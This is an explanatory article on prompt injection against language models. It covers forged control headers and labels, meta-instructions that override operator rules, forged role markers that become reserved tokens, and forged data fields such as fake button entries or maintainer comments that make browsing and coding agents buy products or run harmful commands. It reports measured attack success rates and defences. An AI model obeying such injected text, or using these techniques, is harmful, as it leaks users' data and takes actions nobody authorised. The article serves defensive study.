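# Forged headers and overriding instructions in language-model prompts, and the defences of signing, random checks and enforcement outside the model

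## Safety controls written into the prompt, and who else can write there

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. In a chat product, the user types only part of the prompt. The company's software adds instructions for the model, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, and the results of tools such as web search. Many of the instructions concern safety, such as which subjects the model should decline, which data it should withhold and which sources it should trust. A prompt-level safety control is a rule, label or reminder of this kind that works only if the model follows it, because nothing else in the system enforces it.

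Text from other people also reaches the model through the prompt. A user, or anyone who writes a web page that the application fetches, can write a line that looks like one of the application's own, or an instruction meant to override the rules. Both are forms of prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input to make the model depart from its operator's instructions. Proposed defences include random markers, cryptographic signatures, and code outside the model that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model writes.

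### Standing rules, reminders and headers

The most familiar prompt-level control is a standing rule in the system prompt, the block of instructions that an application puts before the conversation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sends a system prompt at the start of every conversation in its own apps, and publishes one version for each current model on its *System prompts* page. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, contains rules against weapons details and malicious code, as well as much narrower rules. For example, Claude must not give a dose from memory when a parent asks about a child's medicine and it cannot find the product's label.

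Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the safety instructions in its system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with the same model accessed through the company's programming interface (API) with no system prompt. For the earlier models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that some responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse and that parts of child safety needed work, and it largely dealt with both by editing the system prompt. Those edits do not carry over to the API. Part of the safe behaviour that the public sees therefore comes from the system prompt, and a company that builds on the model without it has to write its own equivalent.

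A system prompt appears once, at the start of a conversation that can run for hours, so some applications also use a per-turn instruction, which they insert again at each turn. In Self-Reminder, an early example that Xie and colleagues proposed in 2023, the application wraps each user message in a short text that reminds the model to answer responsibly. Providers now build the idea into their products. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how a developer can add a message with the role "system" after the user's latest message or after a batch of tool results. A beta setting limits such a message to a single turn. The message stays in the stored conversation, but the model no longer receives its text once a later user message exists, so copies of a reminder do not pile up. A system message takes priority over a user message when the two conflict, and a later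 system message takes priority over an earlier one.

The third kind of control is the control header, a line or field that the application adds to a message to state the message's source, status or applicable policy. Headers are common in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the application looks up documents relevant to a question and pastes them into the prompt, often with labels showing each document's source and whether the model may quote it.

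Anthropic's consumer app, claude.ai, combines all three. Its system prompt lists six named reminders, such as "cyber_warning" and "ethics_reminder", that Anthropic may send when an automatic classifier fires or some other condition is met. The reminder for long conversations is added to the end of the user's own message, where the user can also write. In the system prompt, Anthropic warns Claude that users may add tagged text and attribute it to Anthropic, so Claude should treat tagged content in the user's turn with caution. Anthropic also states there that it never sends reminders that reduce Claude's restrictions. This rule lets the model reject a forged permission from its content alone, without working out who wrote it. But the rule is itself a prompt-level control, and it helps less against a forged reminder that tightens the restrictions and makes the assistant refuse ordinary work.

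### A support assistant

Suppose a payments company gives its support staff an assistant. A staff member asks it to draft a reply to a customer who disputes a payment. The application retrieves the case file, which holds the other party's account number and a letter from the customer. At each turn the application also adds one line of its own:

> Turn 7. Source: application. Rule: do not disclose account numbers.

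The customer's letter contains a line in the same format. It gives a turn number, names the application as its source, and states a rule allowing account numbers in replies. If the model treats that line as coming from the application, the draft may disclose the other party's account number to someone with no right to it.

The two lines are easy to tell apart in the application's memory, where the prompt is a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant, sometimes tool) and some content. The application's own line came from one part of the program and the letter came from a database, and a programmer could identify the variable that holds each.

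The list then goes through the chat template, the formatting rules that turn it into a single sequence. The template puts a role marker at the start of each message to show who sent it, and usually another marker at the end. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are short runs of characters, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Most role markers use reserved tokens, which the vocabulary keeps for control purposes. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an explainer from the security company HiddenLayer, gives the example of a vocabulary with 128,000 ordinary tokens and reserved tokens numbered from 128,001 upwards. Some software tokenizes each message separately and then inserts the markers, and some renders everything as text first and then tokenizes it. Whether an outsider's text can become a real reserved token depends on that order and on the tokenizer's settings.

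The model receives one row of numbers, each representing a token. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the row, and repeats. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, says that beneath "all the chat abstractions", chat models still just continue a sequence of tokens.

The boundary between the company's rule and the customer's letter depends on how the application built the prompt. If it put the letter in a message of its own, a role marker separates the two. If it pasted its line, the staff member's request and the case file into one user message, as many RAG systems do, there is only ordinary text between them. In either case, the words "Source: application" become the same numbers in the letter as in the genuine line, and no token carries a record of who supplied it. This is also true of the tags in angle brackets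 that many developers use to fence off parts of a prompt, which, as Yeung points out, tokenize exactly like any other string a user provides.

*Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (Zhu, 2026) uses *S* for the trusted text that the application controls, *D* for the text of the retrieved documents, and *R*(*S*, *D*) for the prompt that the software renders from them. The application holds *S* and *D* separately, but the model receives only *R*(*S*, *D*). If *R* simply joins the two texts, a rule at the end of *S* produces the same prompt as the same rule at the start of *D*. No amount of training could teach a model to tell whether the company or the customer wrote the rule, because its input is identical in both cases.

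Role markers improve on this, provided that outsiders cannot produce them. The two cases then yield different sequences, so the information about the source is at least present. Whether the model uses it depends on training. Developers show the model many conversations in which a less trusted message conflicts with a more trusted one and the answer follows the more trusted one, and the model learns to do the same. Yeung describes safeguards of this kind as "fundamentally probabilistic rather than absolute", which seems right. A model can follow an untrusted message or ignore a trusted one. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which it trained to resist injections in tool results, can mistake a genuine system message placed directly after a tool result for untrusted text and ignore it, even though the service accepts system messages in that position.

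A developer who copies a retrieved document into a system message gives the document's author the operator's authority. In its documentation, Anthropic tells developers not to do this.

### Three attackers

How much effect a forged or overriding line can have depends on who can write it. The three relevant attackers differ in what they can write and what they can alter.

The user types messages to the assistant. In the example, this would be a staff member who wants an account number that the company's rule withholds. The user cannot edit the system prompt or delete the application's line, but can write as much text next to that line as the application accepts, and can try again after a refusal. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* calls attacks by the user "direct prompt injection".

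In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the hostile text is in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. The customer who wrote the letter is such an attacker. Zhu assumes an attacker who cannot touch the system prompt, the model, the safety policy, the search system or the user's question, and can only write text that the search system may fetch, such as a support ticket, a wiki entry or a comment on a web page. This attacker is weak by the usual standards of computer security, but a great many people fit the description. Anthropic says of web-browsing assistants that "every webpage an agent visits is a potential vector for attack."

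An intermediary on the network path has more power than either. Requests often pass through a gateway that logs them or routes them to one of several models, or through a reseller of model access. Encryption protects a request from eavesdroppers only as far as the machine the application connects to, so a gateway holds the whole prompt in readable form. Whoever controls it can delete the company's rule instead of imitating it, change "do not disclose" to "disclose", or resend an old message. They can also rewrite the model's reply on its way back. Signatures make the most obvious sense against this attacker because they reveal changes made to a message after its author signed it, but signing the application's line does not stop the customer from writing their own text in a letter.

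### Forging a header and overriding a rule

The line in the letter is an example of header forgery, which is text that imitates a control header so that the model attributes it to the application or another trusted source. Zhu distinguishes header forgery from other injections because it need not contain a command. A label such as "source status: verified" contains no command, but it can still do damage if the model takes it for the application's judgement of the document.

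A meta-instruction is an instruction about other instructions, such as one that cancels them, redefines their terms or claims an exemption. For example, the customer could have written in the body of the letter, under their own name, that earlier rules on account numbers do not apply to this dispute. The customer would not be lying about who wrote the instruction. If the model obeyed it, the failure would concern authority, because the model would have let a customer decide something that only the company may decide.

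An attacker can combine the two by putting a cancellation inside a forged header, but they call for different defences. A perfect test of which lines the application wrote would catch the forged header but not the customer's open request for an exemption, which really does come from the customer. A developer also cannot just teach the model to ignore every meta-instruction, because applications depend on them. For example, when the company turns off a special mode halfway through a session, it sends an instruction that withdraws an earlier one.

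Discussions of these attacks often conflate four questions about a line in a prompt: who wrote it, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether its author is authorised to decide the matter, and whether it is safe to follow. Some cases involving the support assistant show that answering one question does not settle the others.

| Line that reaches the model | Who wrote it? | Altered on the way? | May its author decide this? | Safe to follow? |
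|---|---|---|---|---|
| The application's own line at turn 7 | The application | No | Yes | Yes |
| The look-alike line in the letter | The customer | No | No | No |
| The application's line after a gateway removes "not" | The application, except for the change | Yes | The application may, the gateway may not | No |
| A line that permits disclosure because of a bug in the application | The application | No | Yes | No |
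| A request in the letter for a reply in large print | The customer | No | No, the staff member decides | Yes |

People tend to forget the row with the bug. The line is authentic and intact, and its author has every right to set the policy, but following it still leaks an account number. Properly set up cryptography can settle the first two questions with great confidence. The third needs a policy on who may decide what. The fourth needs a judgement about consequences, for which an authentic source is only partial evidence.

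### Counting successes

Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model or agent does what the attacker wanted. Each study sets its own attacker goal, judge of the outcome and number of attempts per trial, so two rates that look comparable can measure different things.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested seven attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns, using 120 harmful tasks, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The average success rate was 74.9%. A multi-turn version of Self-Reminder reduced it to 44.0%, but full compliance with harmless requests on sensitive subjects also fell, from 93.0% to 61.1%. A defence can always lower the attack success rate by refusing more, so the drop in attack success means little without the compliance figures. The success rate also rises with the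 number of attempts. For an automated single-turn attack on the same undefended model, Miah and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.5% with three tries and 90.8% with ten.

Zhu's measure is closer to the support assistant. A trial counts as unsafe if the reply reproduces all or part of a fake credential that a system-side instruction told the model to protect. Some models leak without any attack, so the quantity of interest is the lift:

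*lift* = (unsafe rate with the forged label) − (unsafe rate with the same safety rule and no forged label)

For the support assistant, one would count the drafts that contain the account number when the letter includes the look-alike line, then subtract the number that contain it when the line is left out.

Rates like these come from tests on a fixed collection of attacks, so they don't show how often an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, could succeed. Attackers can often learn how a defence works easily. When HiddenLayer assessed the AI coding editor Cursor, a leak of its system prompt showed which tags the application used, and Yeung describes how the attack placed matching tags in a code repository for the assistant to read. Miah and colleagues' defence has the model check each conversation for eleven kinds of manipulation before it answers, and they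 acknowledge that an attacker who knows the list could write prompts that avoid everything on it. A customer who has seen the support assistant's header once can forge it by copying the wording and guessing the turn number.

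## Forged headers and labels in ordinary text

The staff member asked the assistant for a reply. The forged line in the customer's letter contained no instruction and only made the account number look like something the company was willing to disclose.

Assistants have to act on such labels to be useful. If a company marks one document "public" and another "internal", staff want the assistant to quote only the first. A forged label exploits that behaviour. When a retrieved document's author forges a header, Zhu calls it document-authored control-signal impersonation. The forged text may imitate metadata, a claim of provenance or authority, or a disclosure policy. In the more familiar attack, command-style injection, the attacker directly instructs the model to override its policy or reveal a value.

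### A label against a safety rule

Zhu measured the lift from a forged label, meaning the increase in unsafe disclosure of a fake credential that the model had been told to protect. The line containing the credential stayed the same, and only the label around it changed. Each attack's baseline used the same model, task and document template. The tests covered six model settings, usually with 200 samples per condition.

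When a summary or diagnosis was enough for the user, models often answered safely whatever the label. When the user pressed for an exact copy of the configuration lines, the request conflicted with the safety rule, and a forged label could make unsafe disclosure more likely. Under this strong pressure to copy, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of unsafe disclosure rose from 0.5% to 28.0%, give or take about six points at this sample size. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate was already 53.0% without an attack and rose to 91.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Low's rate rose from zero to 10.5% when the label presented the text as an official note.

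Zhu then compared forged labels with commands, keeping the secret, the questions and the scoring fixed. These are the unsafe disclosure rates:

| Model setting | Average, labels | Average, commands | Strongest label | Strongest command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 96.7% | 72.8% | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.3% | 85.3% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.5% | 85.1% | 92.0% | 89.5% |
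| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.5% | 30.0% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 5.0% | 13.25% | 14.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Commands worked better than forged labels on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Low, so labels are not always the stronger attack. GPT-5.5 rarely leaked the secret. The most effective label against it succeeded in three of 200 samples (1.5%), too few to support much of a comparison. Labels worked much better than commands on GLM-4.7, but in another of Zhu's experiments that model leaked the secret in 99.0% of baseline samples, with no attack. A label could hardly raise that rate, and the commands may just have made the model more cautious.

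### What a filter looks for

Many injection filters search incoming text for signs of a command, such as the words "ignore", "override" or "reveal". Zhu's command payloads contained 3.25 such cues on average, while the forged labels contained none and were shorter.

Zhu tested both families against two prompt-injection detectors, listed as DeepSeek and Gemini, and counted the cases in which the detector missed the payload and the target model then leaked the secret. The DeepSeek detector flagged 72.9% of the commands but only 2.0% of the labels. Without a detector, commands succeeded more often than labels against DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 30.0% against 20.5%, but with this detector in place, commands succeeded 7.1% of the time and labels 20.2%. The Gemini detector did much better, flagging every command and 68.2% of the labels, which left 7.2% of label attacks both unflagged and successful. A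 filter can evidently learn to recognise forged labels, but testing it only on commands does not show whether it does.

It is less clear that these labels work because they look official. Zhu also tried a weakly worded permission to quote the text, with no command words and none of the metadata cues on the study's coding list. On DeepSeek V4 Pro it produced a lift of 17.5 points, against 20.5 for the forged labels. On DeepSeek V4 Flash it produced a larger lift than the forged labels, at 36.0 points against 29.8. The converse test, on Qwen3.5-397B, varied the meaning of the label. A label allowing disclosure raised the unsafe rate from a baseline of 68.0% to 91.5%, and labels suggesting an administrator's runbook or a trusted reference raised it to 85.5% and 83.5% respectively. A nonsense label in the same position left the rate at 69.0%, and one forbidding quotation left it at 67.0%. The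 meaning of the label seems to matter more than its format, which is a problem for any filter that looks for text formatted like metadata.

### Separating sources and removing the secret

The same claim of authority can have very different effects in different parts of a prompt. Zhu tested this by placing a cue with the same claim in several positions. DeepSeek V4 Pro made unsafe disclosures in 25.0% of samples when the cue was in document metadata, 15.0% when it was in system text, and none when it was quoted within the document. Gemini 3.1 Pro Low leaked in 87.0% of samples when the cue was in the system text and never when it was in the document. At least in this test, Gemini's behaviour depended on the cue's source in the way a developer would want, while DeepSeek's did not.

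Retrieval also changes the risk, because the search system often cuts documents into chunks and passes on only some of them. A forged label works only if it reaches the model with the secret it is meant to release. When Zhu retrieved paragraph-sized chunks by keyword, the strongest label raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's unsafe rate only from zero to 3.0%, probably because the label and the secret were split into different chunks. With a hybrid method that also matched text by meaning, the rate reached 47.0%.

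Of the textual remedies, source separation was the most reliable. The application keeps its own text apart from the retrieved documents and tells the model that any label, policy or claim of provenance inside a document is data and cannot change the system's policy. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, this cut disclosure from 19.0% to 0.2% under forged labels and from 31.6% to 0.1% under commands. A general warning about untrusted text was much less effective. In a separate comparison on the same model, the warning reduced the unsafe rate from 20.7% to 13.2%. Marking off the untrusted text reduced it to 4.0%, and strictly dividing trusted instructions from untrusted data reduced it to zero. On Qwen3.5-397B, the warning made the results worse, raising the average from 85.4% to 93.5%. Zhu suggests that it may have drawn attention to the secret.

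However, source separation is still a prompt-level control, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was a favourable case. In the hybrid retrieval test, source separation reduced Qwen3.5-397B's unsafe rate from as high as 98.0% to 20.5%, but DeepSeek V4 Flash still leaked in 75.5% of samples and GLM-4.7 in 91.5%.

Redaction does not depend on the model following instructions. Zhu's software retrieved the same documents but replaced the secret with a placeholder before building the prompt. Disclosure fell to zero on both models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Low, as expected, since a model cannot copy a value it never receives. The payments company could do the same with the other party's account number if the assistant never needs it.

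The redaction test also gives reason to treat the smaller figures with caution. In Zhu's first run of a standard retrieval set-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro Low leaked nothing under either of two forged labels. When Zhu reran it for the redaction test, the model leaked in 29.0% and 22.5% of samples with the unredacted versions. Zhu reached several of the models through third-party services, and the rates are best read as measurements of particular settings on particular days.

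### A forged line on a message between agents

Applications can also use labels to lower trust in a message. When one AI agent passes a task to another, the receiving application can label the message as coming from outside, which gives attackers a motive to forge the label of a more trusted sender. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) tested the labels and the forgery together in 1,200 trials.

The attacker in these trials was an agent with valid credentials for A2A (Agent-to-Agent), a protocol for passing tasks between agents. It first asked the target to install a new tool and then to run it. The tool would have opened a connection to the attacker and sent back a decoy file of secrets. Han tested five models from Chinese developers with three frontends, the software that gives a model its tools, permissions and instructions. The frontends were hermes-agent, openclaw and Claude Code.

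The experiment varied the receiving application's label and the attacker's message. The weak label stated only that the message had arrived over A2A. The strong label also called it untrusted external input and told the model not to follow instructions inside it or disclose secrets. A statement in the system prompt reinforced the strong label. The attacker either sent the message plain or put one line before it presenting it as a direct message from the user. Each of the four combinations ran 20 times on every pairing of frontend and model.

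A single attack success rate would hide where the defence worked, so Han sorted the outcomes into four classes:

| Class | What happened | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| A, semantic refusal | The model recognised the request as malicious and did nothing harmful | 609 (50.8%) |
| B, partial delivery | The model carried out part of the request, or failed for some reason unrelated to the agent's protections | 17 (1.4%) |
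| C, agent-layer interception | The model went along with it, but a tool restriction, file restriction, sandbox or network rule stopped the attack | 234 (19.5%) |
| D, penetration | The secrets reached the attacker | 340 (28.3%) |

The semantic breach rate is the share of trials in which the model did not refuse (classes B, C and D). A label mainly affects whether the model refuses. Without the distinction between C and D, readers could credit a label with stopping an attack that a file restriction had stopped. A language model judged each trial twice, and a human decided the 91 cases in which the verdicts differed.

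Both labels lowered the breach rate for the plain message. On openclaw the rate was 84% with no label, 69% with the weak label and 28% with the strong one. On Claude Code the rates were 74%, 42% and 13%. Hermes-agent comes with the strong label built in, and Han did not remeasure it without one.

These falls are less certain than they look, because Han measured the unlabelled baselines on different days from the labelled trials. In an earlier batch with the same attack, unlabelled openclaw agents refused 39% of the time, so the breach rate was 61%. Against that figure, the strong label's advantage on openclaw shrinks from 56 points to 33, and the weak label's disappears. Han also ran a small same-day check that alternated unlabelled and weakly labelled trials. With the weak label, the breach rate was 76.7% rather than 86.7% on openclaw and 56.7% rather than 73.3% on Claude Code, but with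 30 trials per group neither difference was statistically significant. The check did not include the strong label. The strong label's effect is large enough that drift between days probably cannot explain it all, but the 56-point estimate is not reliable enough to treat as a stable property of the label.

Some of the strong label's success on Claude Code also came from blocking harmless actions along with harmful ones. Han asked the agents to register a harmless calculator tool, which resembles the first step of the attack. With no label, the DeepSeek and GLM models completed this task in 95% and 100% of trials. With the strong label, their completion rates fell to 15% and zero. A file restriction caused most of DeepSeek's failures, while GLM refused every time. MiniMax-M3 was unaffected. On openclaw, all three models completed every harmless task, so the lower breach rate there did not come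 from refusing everything.

### Reading the forgery results

The forged line had quite different effects on the three frontends. Each rate in this table comes from 100 trials, pooled over the five models:

| Frontend | Label | Breach rate, plain message | Breach rate, forged line | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Weak | 42% | 49% | +7 (not significant) |
| Claude Code | Strong | 13% | 52% | +39 |
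| openclaw | Weak | 69% | 86% | +17 |
| openclaw | Strong | 28% | 23% | −5 (not significant) |
| hermes-agent | Weak | 72% | 71% | −1 (not significant) |
| hermes-agent | Strong | 34% | 52% | +18 |

On Claude Code, one forged line removed the benefit of the strong label, since the breach rate was then about the same with either label. On hermes-agent, the forged line removed roughly half of the benefit. On openclaw, it removed none, and it helped the attacker only when the label was weak.

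Han also fitted a statistical model to all the trials together, allowing for differences between frontends and between language models. In the fitted model, forging the line multiplied the odds of a breach (breaches divided by refusals) by a factor about twice as large under the strong label as under the weak one. The odds ratio for this interaction was 2.10, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 3.98 and a p-value of 0.022. If forgery had the same effect under both labels, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

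In the pooled results, forgery raised the breach rate from 61% to 69% under the weak label and from 25% to 42% under the strong one. The strong label therefore prevented 36 breaches per 100 attacks without the forged line and 26 with it. It was still worth having on average, but openclaw went against that average. The interval is also wide enough that the interaction between forgery and label strength could be very small.

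The experiment cannot show which feature of a frontend made the difference, because the three differ in their prompts, permissions and handling of messages. Even the strong labels differed slightly. On openclaw, the label gave the sending agent's name as "user", because the gateway did not pass on the real name. Results also varied by model. Under the strong label, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each refused all 60 plain messages, while Kimi-K2.7-Code let through 61.7% of plain messages and 95.0% of those with the forged line.

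In a further 320 trials, Han placed a short record, again containing no command, in the agent's own memory. These records had a larger effect than any label. The breach rate was 40.0% without a record, 81.2% when the record described the agent carrying out the same request earlier, and 6.2% when it described a refusal.

The forged line was one fixed sentence, and the attack followed one script. An attacker who studied each frontend and adjusted the wording might do much better than 52%. Like Zhu's study, this is a preprint by a single author.

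### Forged identifiers and authors

A forged policy label changes what the model takes to be allowed. Other trusted text in a prompt settles matters of fact, such as who wrote a comment or which number belongs to which button, and an outsider can forge that too. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, make this a separate category. Their distinction is easiest to see in symbols. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data that a tool generates itself, *U* the untrusted data that outsiders can write, and *A* the text that an attacker adds to *U*. In instruction injection, the model responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

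*LLM*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *LLM*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In agent data injection, it responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data:

*LLM*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *LLM*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

Their first attack works on web-browsing agents. The agent gives the model a numbered list of a page's buttons and text instead of the page's full code. The model chooses a number, and ordinary code clicks the matching item. The attacker writes a product review containing a fake list entry for a "read more" button, with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model chooses that number to read more, and the agent clicks "Buy Now" and places an order. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random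 identifiers that the attacker could not guess.

In a second attack, the attacker forges a comment by a project's maintainer. A developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a maintainer suggested in an online discussion. The attacker posts a comment whose text includes what looks like a separate comment by a maintainer, recommending a harmful command. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all treated the fake comment as the maintainer's and ran the command. The researchers also forged records of the agent's own tool calls, including a code review that never took place.

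In these attacks the model can follow every rule it has. The developer told the agent to trust only the maintainer, and it ran only what it took to be the maintainer's fix. The remedy for a forged policy label therefore does not work here. An application can rule that nothing inside a document may change its policy, because it does not need policies from outsiders. But it does need to know who wrote each comment, and the genuine author's name reaches the model in the same tool result as the attacker's text. The company's support assistant has the same weakness. A letter could include a fake case-file entry, apparently by the fraud team, recording that the disputed account belongs to the customer. The rule against disclosing the other party's number would still be in force, but it would seem not to apply.

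### Punctuation that software ignores

Software has long dealt with forged fields by checking punctuation. In JSON, a common format for tool results, quotation marks and braces show where each field begins and ends. If a comment contains a quotation mark, the software escapes it by putting a backslash before it. Any program that reads the record then treats the mark as part of the comment, so the boundary between the author field and the comment is exact.

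A language model applies no such exact rule. Choi and colleagues tested six models, all versions from the second half of 2025, on records in which the forged fields used escaped quotation marks. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of the JSON attacks. They did so in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on lists of web-page elements, where the agents did no escaping. The forged punctuation did not have to closely match the real punctuation. With GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks and 38.8% with dollar signs in their place. Using a complete fake record mattered more than using the right characters, and incomplete records succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0% of attacks.

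Stripping such characters from outsiders' text cut attack success on JSON to 3.0% or less. It also lowered accuracy on harmless JSON tasks from 81–85% to 68–72%, because the same characters appear in web addresses, file paths and other material the agent needs.

The researchers added 108 data-injection attacks to AgentDojo, a simulated office, banking and travel environment for testing agents, and ran them on GPT-5.2. The existing instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the new attacks 49.1%. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for incoming text, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 new attacks. A second guard checked whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108, as might be expected when the agent is still doing the user's task. It sent the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one.

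The attacker needs to know the format of the records. The researchers could often read it in open source code or in the agent's visible output, but for some products they had to get the model to reveal it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged their reports. Choi writes in *Agent Data Injection*, a short post from the research group, that the attack on Claude in Chrome also worked on the later Claude Opus 4.8.

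The agents' users could not be relied on to catch the forgery either. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking but did not say which button it would click. Claude Code asked before running the harmful command and told the developer that the maintainer had suggested it.

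## Forged role markers and the tokenizer

Choi and colleagues wrote their forged comments and list entries in ordinary tokens. An attacker who copies a role marker may do better, because the server may convert the copy into the same reserved token that the chat template uses. In the payments company's support assistant, the customer's letter could contain the characters that end a message, followed by those that open a system message and a rule allowing the assistant to disclose account numbers. If the software converts those characters into reserved tokens, the model receives a second system message in the same form as the company's own. This is role spoofing, which makes a model attribute text to a more trusted sender than the real one.

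*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) wrapped injected instructions in forged role markers and raised the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%. An attacker can also use the markers to put a whole fake conversation in a single tool result, in which an invented user and assistant gradually work up to the attacker's request.

### The same characters as one token or several

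Many tokenizers work in two stages. First they search the text for strings in a table of tokens that the model's developer added to the ordinary vocabulary, and replace each match with its token number. Then a subword model cuts the remaining text into ordinary tokens. In Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the table turns the twelve-character marker that opens a message into one reserved token. Without the table, the subword model cuts the marker into six ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to the same text, so the request and the server's logs look the same either way.

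The attacker chooses the characters, but whoever runs the server controls the tokenizer, and so decides whether the model receives a forged marker as a reserved token or as ordinary text. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) placed six role and tool markers in user messages and tool results in vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models. All of them reached the model as reserved tokens. The tokenizer has to recognise markers because the template writes them as text, but once the whole prompt is a single string, it can't distinguish the template's markers from a copy in the customer's letter.

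Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, passed on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared special tokens in user text to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Such text can also crash the process that serves the model. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), a security advisory about vLLM, anyone who can send text to the server can cause this by writing the placeholder for an image or video without supplying one.

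Some software lets developers guard against forged tokens. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has a function that ignores special tokens when it encodes text, as the copy of its source code at GeneNetwork shows. The template engine in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, marks input text to protect against forged tokens. A hosted service can also reject any message that contains a reserved string. Zhan and colleagues studied open models on servers that use none of these protections.

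### How much the reserved token adds

A forged marker might influence a model because its text looks like the start of a message, or because its token is the one that starts real messages. Earlier attacks usually changed the text and the token together, but Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only the tokens.

They used InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives an agent a user's task and a simulated tool result containing the attacker's instruction. Their forged block ended the tool result, added a system message containing the instruction, and then opened a new user message. The attack succeeded if the agent's next output called the tool the attacker wanted. They tested each model on 400 cases in which that tool would do direct harm and 400 in which it would steal data.

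Splitting the markers into ordinary tokens also lengthens the prompt by 7 to 33 tokens, which could affect the model's behaviour on its own. The researchers therefore made a comparison prompt that kept the reserved tokens but split some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the two prompts were equally long. The difference in success is the identity gap:

*identity gap* = (attack success rate with reserved tokens) − (attack success rate with split tokens)

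Both sides have the same text and the same number of tokens. In the table below, "plain words" means the same injection with labels such as "System:" instead of markers.

| Model | Attack | Reserved tokens | Split tokens | Plain words | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 (not significant) |
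| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |

On three of the four model families, the reserved tokens raised the attacker's success rate by 39 to 66 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, a template made of split markers did worse than plain words. The added length hardly mattered, since lengthening a prompt that kept its reserved tokens changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points. The large gaps also appeared in fresh samples of cases, and those on Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B were almost the same when the researchers ran the models with a different program.

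Qwen3-8B differs from the other models but is no safer. The attack with split markers still succeeded 75.3% of the time on direct harm, because this model recognises a forged message largely from its text. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate on Qwen3-8B by 39.1 points, but changed it by less than 10 points in either direction on the other models.

Qwen3-8B also writes out its reasoning before it acts. With reasoning turned off, success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, success with reserved tokens rose slightly, and the identity gap widened to 49.8 points. Zhan and colleagues infer that the model acts on the forged message directly when the reserved token is present, but otherwise has to work out from the text that a new message has begun, and often does so in its reasoning.

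The choice of measurement can hide the effect of splitting role markers. Deng and colleagues had earlier split the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B and found that the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that reserved tokens did not matter. Zhan and colleagues measured the same probability on their own cases and found almost the same shift. But when they counted successful attacks, splitting the markers lowered the success rate by 54 points. The probability had started so close to 100% in every case that splitting the markers barely changed it.

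The gap was smaller in AgentDojo, where an attack counts only if the agent reaches the attacker's goal over a complete task. Across 409 pairs of user task and attack, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B. Attacks also succeed less often there to begin with. On the banking tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, for example, splitting the markers cut attack success from 22.5% to 6.7%, while the agent still completed the user's own task about as often.

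### Attackers who avoid reserved tokens

A server that splits every reserved marker seems well defended against a copied template. Whether this also stops an adaptive attacker depends on what the model recognises in the reserved token.

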